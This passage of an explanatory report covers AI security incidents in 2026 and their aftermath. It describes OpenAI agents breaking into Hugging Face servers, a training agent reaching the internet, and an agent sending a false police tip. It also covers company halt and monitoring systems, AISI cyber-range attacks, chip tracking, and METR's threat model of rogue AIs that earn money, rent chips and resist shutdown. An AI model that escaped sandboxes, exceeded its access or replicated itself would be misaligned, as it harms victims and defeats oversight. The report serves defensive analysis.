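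The false tip gave the model no resources, and a police officer could have dismissed it in a few minutes. But Anthropic had a record of the action from the first day and did not find it for ten weeks. Complete logs are of limited use for detection if no person or program checks them soon afterwards.

Victims can also wait a long time to hear from the company. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until after Anthropic found it on 28 September. Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July, a week after the agents' main activity on its systems had ended.

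*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This could help with the problem from May, when one team's observation did not reach the people who needed it. The known delays probably understate the problem, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

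### What the companies changed

OpenAI first had to stop the models involved. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. Even with the whole company looking, OpenAI did not find and shut down the last version it meant to turn off, which was from the same family, until 29 July.

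In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

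If both targets are met, a serious case should stop within about an hour. In July, the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters, so stopping them within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent much of the damage. The new rule also makes pausing the default unless staff can rule out a problem. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

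On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). An alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, so most of the delay now came from stopping the agent.

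OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. In November, it set out its later safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including containing models in sandboxes during research. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch behaviour like the false tip.

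OpenAI has also built a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. As it explains in *Control Room*, the system connects every job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so an agent could not keep running by crashing it. The system's central record should make it easier to find a forgotten model like the one discovered on 29 July.

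The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job. On 27 June the staff decided against stopping, so a faster halt system would have made no difference. On 19 July most of the five and a half hours passed before responders began to stop anything. A faster system would have helped most on 20 September, when OpenAI received an alert within minutes but the training run failed to stop. In the other cases, the delay came from noticing the activity, understanding it or telling the right people, and OpenAI's new halt system does not speed up any of those steps. The automatic stop for internet access avoids the wait for a human decision, but only for one kind of event that software can recognise.

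In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a long-term aim, because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

The new sandboxes have the same difficulty. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack them, and the findings listed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in a test is much better than learning about them from a victim. But the sandboxes must also hold the next model while it is being trained, and that model may be able to find flaws that the current ones missed.

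## Hardening software against AI attackers

OpenAI could rebuild its own servers after the July intrusion, but the organisations an agent might attack have to rely on their own defences. Hardening a computer system means changing it so that attacks fail more often or do less damage. Nearly all hardening methods were developed before AI agents existed.

### How engineers harden a system

Many break-ins start with a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers did not intend. Engineers look for flaws by reading code, feeding programs malformed input until they crash, and hiring people to attack the programs. When a flaw is found, the program's maintainers write a patch, a corrected version that every organisation using the program has to install. Attackers can use the flaw against an organisation until it installs the patch, and they can study the published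 patch to see where the flaw is.

Nobody finds every flaw, so engineers also limit what an intruder can do once inside. They give each person and program only the permissions the job requires, and they divide the network into parts with filters between them. An intruder who steals a password for the payroll system then can't use it to reach the source code.

Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee for a small piece of software. Engineers write an exact statement of what the program should do, then a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a computer checks the proof. The guarantee covers only what is in the statement, so it does not rule out a faulty chip or an administrator who gives away a password. Writing these proofs has also taken a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines that researchers verified in 2009, ran to around 200,000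 lines.

Finally, security teams watch for intruders. Software records logins, network connections and file access, and raises an alarm at odd patterns, such as one server scanning others on its network. As with the monitors inside AI companies, most of these alarms are false.

### Why attackers need only one path

Suppose a company has 20 services that anyone can reach from the internet, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company disconnects 15 of the services, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though it has not fixed any flaws.

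A defender controls the system an attacker is trying to break into. The defender decides what connects to what, has the source code, and can privately attack the system as often as it likes before anyone else does. It can also put alarms where only an intruder would go. An attacker usually has to learn the layout from outside without being noticed. AI makes it much easier to search for a way in, which helps whoever searches first and acts on the result.

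### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The best evidence on how well AI agents can attack whole networks comes from AISI. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over without human help.

*The Last Ones*, one of AISI's earlier cyber ranges, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

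Mythos Preview could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and raised the score on *The Last Ones* to 6 of 10.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It designed the network with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. The designers worked out how someone might attack the network, and experts reviewed its security. AISI did not build in a route for attackers, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers had missed.

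AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty.

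GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Since every run succeeded, $10,000 would pay for roughly 60 attacks on networks like this one. Both models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

The test differed from a real attack in several ways:

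- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

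Because of the starting access, the test mostly measured the ability to move through a network, and much less the ability to get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The accidental foothold is fairly realistic for an agent inside an AI company, since such an agent already has access to internal machines.

The missing security team is a more serious gap. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. The NCSC also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection is useful only if they respond faster than OpenAI did in July.

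Safeguards matter mainly against people who misuse the public version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, ten would still give a 59% chance of at least one success. An agent that starts hacking in the middle of another task has not been asked to hack, so it may never refuse.

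Results were less dramatic in another set of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that the security company built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is also a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed to solve 140. AISI's network may have had one weakness that suited these models well, and a single network cannot show how common such weaknesses are.

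Still, AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for longer. It took five months to build, and the UK's AI minister said nobody expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

### The case that AI helps defenders more

Defenders can run the same models as attackers, and with better information. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes AI systems acting as "friendly attackers" that find flaws, write patches and test them. They can also sort security alerts and rewrite old software in languages that prevent common memory errors. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so he has an interest in the defensive uses of their products.

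AISI has tried some of this on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for setup mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a different argument in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He thinks that AI labour could make it affordable to follow security practices that are too slow or annoying when people have to carry them out. He focuses on insider threats, because most outside attackers first have to impersonate an insider, and proposes four changes:

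- An AI reads every command an employee types before it runs. It blocks and reports very suspicious commands, and marks mildly suspicious ones for later review.
- Employees lose the power to run sensitive commands. They describe the task in English, and an AI writes and runs the command. An attacker would find it harder to hide something harmful in a plain request than in a carefully written command.
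- An AI writes very detailed permissions for each program. Tools for this already exist, such as SELinux for the Linux operating system, but Shlegeris says almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so tedious to configure.
- An AI investigates every automatic alert, including the many that staff have no time for.

Shlegeris assumes a trusted AI, meaning one that is not trying to undermine the security measures. He suggests that companies could use the same methods to restrain a more capable model they do not trust, treating that model as they would the employee. He also thinks an attacker would struggle to practise. Even if a spy could fool the AI on the hundredth attempt, the company might catch and dismiss the spy after the first.

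One commenter asked whether any AI would be capable enough to do the job and still safe enough to trust with it. Another argued that security systems are themselves targets, since an attacker who subverted the AI guards could use them to delete evidence or fabricate a case against an employee who had noticed something. A third said that AI review needs complete logs, which many organisations do not keep, and that staff who know one tool is monitored can use another. The same commenter added that employees resist changes that slow their work, and that AI does little to overcome that resistance.

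Shlegeris is unsure whether these methods would greatly reduce the overall risk. His argument seems most convincing for the AI companies, which have the strongest models and large security teams. Even there, someone has to act on what an investigation finds, and OpenAI's staff did not do so after the June alert.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders early access to models they considered too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

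Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them, at least where outsiders can count the fixes. Anthropic publishes a record of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the security company VulnCheck has compared successive versions of it. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which maintainers had fixed 202. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 and 217 by November, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 recorded fixes.

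Some of the findings had little use. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to spend time checking wrong reports.

These counts exclude some of the most important work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck also sells security information and has followed Glasswing sceptically since the start.

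Anthropic's later figures are more favourable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects, of which 629 (about 12%) were confirmed as patched. The total is far below VulnCheck's 37,966, so the two evidently count different things, but both show that far more flaws have been found than fixed. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, where it did not have to persuade anyone else to do the work.

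Partial repair may achieve little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender fixes 90 of them, and an attacker independently finds 20 at random. The chance that at least one of those 20 is still open is about 90%. If the defender fixes 99, the chance falls to 20%. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs, so a defender gains much more by fixing every flaw in a small, exposed program than by fixing some of the flaws in every program.

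### Patching delays and old equipment

A patch only protects organisations that have installed it. An organisation that installs patches once a month leaves a newly published flaw unpatched for about 15 days on average, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took a little over five hours. The NCSC now asks organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours. Some cannot do this safely, because a bad patch can stop a hospital or a factory from working.

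Half-finished repairs are a particular problem with AI attackers, because one attacker can build on another's progress. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. OpenAI's agents similarly picked up a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind.

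Manufacturers may have stopped making patches for old equipment. The NCSC advises organisations to disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken into it. Many operators cannot afford to replace old equipment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

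Meserole says water, energy, healthcare and local government have many small, underfunded operators. A town's water utility may have stayed safe so far because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. It loses that protection if an attack costs a few hundred dollars and needs no skilled person.

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's David Chismon still expected AI to favour attackers, who can use it more freely than defenders can.

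Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly between September and late November. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were using familiar methods faster and more cheaply, often with open-weight models. Basic precautions still work against these attacks, which is some comfort to well-run organisations. This also suggests that the immediate problem is more the number of organisations that have left known flaws open than a shortage of discovered flaws.

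An AI trying to gain power may only need to compromise the weakest targets. A badly maintained server can hold a copy of the AI or provide access to money just as well as a secure one. Hardening only the most important systems can protect power stations and weapons laboratories while leaving the AI plenty of places to run.

### Protecting model files

A model's weights are worth more to a rogue agent than almost anything else it could steal, and spies and criminals want them too. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels, which it defines by the attackers that each should stop:

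- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4: most operations by the leading states' cyber agencies.
- SL5: the same agencies' highest-priority operations.

Because model weights are large files, a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the part of its network that stores them. If the weights take up two terabytes, an intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes over a link that carries ten gigabits a second. With a limit of one gigabyte an hour on all outgoing data, the same copy would take 83 days. That gives security staff far longer to notice, although an intruder might compress the file or find a connection that the limit does not cover.

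Outsiders have little information about where the companies fall on RAND's scale. In 2025 Anthropic described its security standard as protection against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against a state programme aimed specifically at the company, which would put it around SL3. In April 2026 an essay on the forum where Shlegeris published his argument was still urging AI companies to publish assessments of their security.

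The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some companies remained far from the top of the scale. Rein's exercise at Anthropic and the July intrusion both exposed weaknesses inside the companies. Neither involved stolen weights, but a state's best hackers would probably have found the same weaknesses.

RAND's levels also assume that the attacker starts outside or has an ordinary employee's access. But a model runs on machines that must hold its weights in usable form, so disk encryption does not protect the weights from an agent that takes over those machines. The company has to keep the agent out of the part of the system that runs the model, and limit what data can leave the building if the agent gets in.

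An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without taking the file. In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. The defence is to monitor accounts for customers who are collecting answers on a large scale, a task that has little to do with guarding servers.

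### Models that anyone can already download

None of this protection applies to open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies once they are released, and anyone who runs a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found they trailed by about four months on individual hacking tasks and seven on *The Last Ones*. In 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A full-length run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

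AISI cautions that the earlier trend may not predict how soon open models will match the recent jumps in ability. But the NCSC expects open models to reach hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If the NCSC is right, keeping the strongest models' weights secret gives defenders perhaps a year to patch or disconnect their most exposed systems. After that, an attack like the one on Zero Energy would no longer require stealing a model or getting past a company's safeguards.

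## Tracking AI chips, and Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone

A stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run, so tracking chips could cover several routes to power at once. Tracking works best for large numbers of chips in known buildings. Tracking small numbers of chips would mean watching far more people. In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what it might take to watch nearly everyone.

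### Why chips look like a chokepoint

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that wants to know where new chips go can start with the records of a few companies.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, so they need a large building and a high-capacity grid connection that the power company would know about. Sixteen can draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses, so a power company would have no reason to notice them.

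Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, but running a finished one takes far fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them could hold the model, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. Chip tracking is therefore much better suited to stopping secret training than to stopping an agent from running a model that already exists.

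### Registers and location checks

A register lists who owns each chip and where it is. Manufacturers know their first buyers, but those buyers can resell the chips and smugglers can move them abroad. US export rules produce only parts of a register. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended licensing to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction. These records show where a chip went when it was sold, but it may have moved since.

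To locate a chip, a company can send it a timed signal. The chip signs its reply with a secret key in the hardware, so that another machine can't answer in its place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server that sent the signal. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Using servers in several places narrows down the chip's location.

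On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programmes. Dylan Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that chips have moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not always to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

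US law did not require location checks as of early December. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Nvidia's announcement just over two weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for the less demanding kinds of check.

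Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress might add chip measures, including location trackers, to the annual defence bill. The head of one advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

All of this effort is aimed at smuggling. A location check would do little against an AI agent that rents computing time, because the chips stay in their approved location.

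### Checks on cloud customers

To stop an agent from renting chips, a cloud provider has to find out who its customers are or what they are doing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways to do this:

- The provider can check a customer's identity before renting out machines, as a bank does before opening an account.
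- Software can scan selected activity for signs of misuse and keep the detailed records only when it finds some.
- The provider can look for unusual patterns of computing, such as a sudden jump in use, without reading the content.

Each method has a serious weakness. Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy law. Scanning is hardest when customers rent bare hardware and run their own models, since the provider may not be able to see what the model reads or writes. Heavy use may be too common to stand out. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. If a scan finds something worrying just as a customer's use jumps, the provider could inspect specific records, unless the activity fits what it knows about a verified customer. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

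The US rule of November 2026 covers one kind of remote customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, said the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence.

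The rule would not cover an agent behind a shell company in Ireland, or anyone who rents a few dozen chips. But it gives large data centres a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and that check might expose a customer with no real owner. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that would also have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan.

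### Inspections and chips that report their use

Inspectors can look for things a remote check misses, such as a hidden room or a chip someone has tampered with. Governments have no general programme for inspecting AI data centres, but Nvidia is starting its own and will send people to check sites overseas, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, so its inspectors are a weak substitute for independent ones.

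A chip could also report what it is doing through remote attestation, in which the hardware sends a signed statement about the software it is running. This could help show whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe these methods as early-stage. Even a finished version would be easy to defeat if nobody knew where the chips were, because an owner could refuse to install the necessary update. Scher and colleagues conclude that robust checks on how people use chips will at first need inspectors with continuing physical access.

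### What an escaped AI could buy

In 2024, METR, the nonprofit that later examined monitoring inside AI companies, studied the danger of an AI that escapes, earns money, pays for chips and runs more copies of itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* examines whether a population of these copies could grow large and survive shutdown attempts.

METR estimated that rogue AIs would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or a manager and ask for a payment. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $17,500, so $200 million would pay for about 11,400 of them. This is a high estimate, because the AIs would have other costs and would compete with human criminals who also use AI.

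METR thought that AIs could probably use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. They could also buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. METR estimated that these chips made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models. The AIs could spread themselves over many small, hidden clusters to avoid shutdown. METR did not find a decisive barrier to any of this, but that is much weaker than predicting that an AI would succeed. An AI would have to do every part competently and keep doing it while the police looked for it.

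METR still gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats. One good reason for doing so is that even 11,400 H100s would be a tiny share of the millions in legitimate use, so a rogue population would struggle to compete with the companies and governments that have the rest. An AI that could run a hidden criminal business could probably also do serious damage without escaping, by using the access its developer gives it.

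### Would it be easy to block the purchases?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from earlier in 2024 by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, an AI safety organisation in Paris, argues that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, each copy can pay for another. The post predicts that growth would eventually level off, but that a model able to hide and adapt would become like an endemic virus, because the copies best at avoiding removal would survive. It gives a 60% chance that this would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

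Critics replied that payment was the weak point. Preventing all online fraud is hard, they argued, but stopping a fraudster from buying large amounts of computing time should be fairly easy. A larger population would also leave more traces.

Others doubted it would be so easy. An AI could pay people to buy chips in shops, order them through intermediaries or set up a fake start-up. If one country imposed strict checks, another might attract business by having none. The week before, one participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each without showing identification. An AI that split into hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security methods, could survive losing many of them.

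The chips would not have to be in one place. In a rough calculation from the debate, a model of about 10 trillion parameters runs across 20 rented machines with eight H100s each. The machines pass each other about 32 kilobytes per token, or piece of a word, so a link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle around 30,000 tokens a second. The person who made the estimate thought this setup was borderline but probably workable.

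The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Even those who thought a rogue AI would be hard to eliminate expected that the world could cut it off from most of the chip supply, and that its position would worsen as manufacturers took more care over newer chips. Controls on purchases could keep the number of rogue copies small without eliminating them. That would help a lot if the danger grows with the number of copies, but much less if a small number could do great harm by hacking or by helping someone make a weapon.

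Events since then have made identity checks at the point of sale look less useful for stopping an AI. Alibaba's ROME agent diverted chips that its developer was already paying for, and OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers without renting anything. Such a check would have made no difference in either case. However, the agents did not run copies of their own models on these machines. Doing so would have needed more computing power and been easier to notice.

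Some agents can also reproduce without moving a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that run on software like OpenClaw, in which the files that distinguish one agent from another take up only about 50 kilobytes. To reproduce, the agent copies those files to another server and starts the program there. The new copy can use a model that a company hosts, so it needs an ordinary server and an account rather than a rack of GPUs. The company selling access to the model is therefore better placed than the chip seller to notice the copy. It can close the account, although the agent may be able to switch to an open-weight model on another host.

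### An agreement to limit training

The broadest detailed plan for tracking chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the plan as a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

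The agreement limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Treatment under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The agreement's upper limit would be low enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Existing models could stay in use.

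To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Under the limit of 16, a person with one unmonitored group of chips could run small experiments, but training a prohibited model would be very slow unless many such groups were used together. Suppose an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum for a common type of calculation. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but take about four years to reach 10²⁴.

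The same arithmetic shows why the plan includes old chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total. They therefore disagree with people who say governments could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

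The agreement also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose checking on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

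Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement, so they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. They also acknowledge that because the agreement would allow chips to exist, a country could leave it and start training quickly. Leaders who suspected a secret project might also abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

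They believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but a year has passed since then. They warn that if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control running models, which would be more invasive. That possibility is less remote now that OpenAI's Astra models have taken over AISI's Zero Energy network. A trillion-parameter model fits on 16 H100s, so a limit of 16 would not stop anyone from running a stolen or open-weight model of that size.

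### Cheaper AI means more to watch

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a training job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need far fewer within a few years:

| Years from now | H100s needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 1,100 |
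| 4 | about 120 |
| 6 | about 14 |
| 8 | 1 or 2 |

After six years the job would fit within the agreement's limit for unmonitored chips. The FLOP thresholds would become ineffective sooner. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, so an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would then take only 10²², the level below which nobody needs permission. Governments could lower the thresholds every year, but each reduction would bring more buildings, companies and people under inspection.

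Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An inspector might get little warning of another idea like that. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although they agree that this is normally a bad idea. They write that if the research continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

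Limits on training also don't cover gains from running a model for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combines them. With it, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for an ordinary gaming computer, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Running a weak model for longer can't give it every ability of a strong one, but a register of large training sites would still be an incomplete guide to what people, or rogue agents, can do with small sites.

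### Bostrom's near-universal surveillance

Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been good for humanity or mixed, but one might destroy the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials such as glass and metal.

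Ordinary policing would fail in that world. Suppose one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. To keep the chance of any success below 10%, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. A check that covers only most people, or only those already under suspicion, would miss far more than that.

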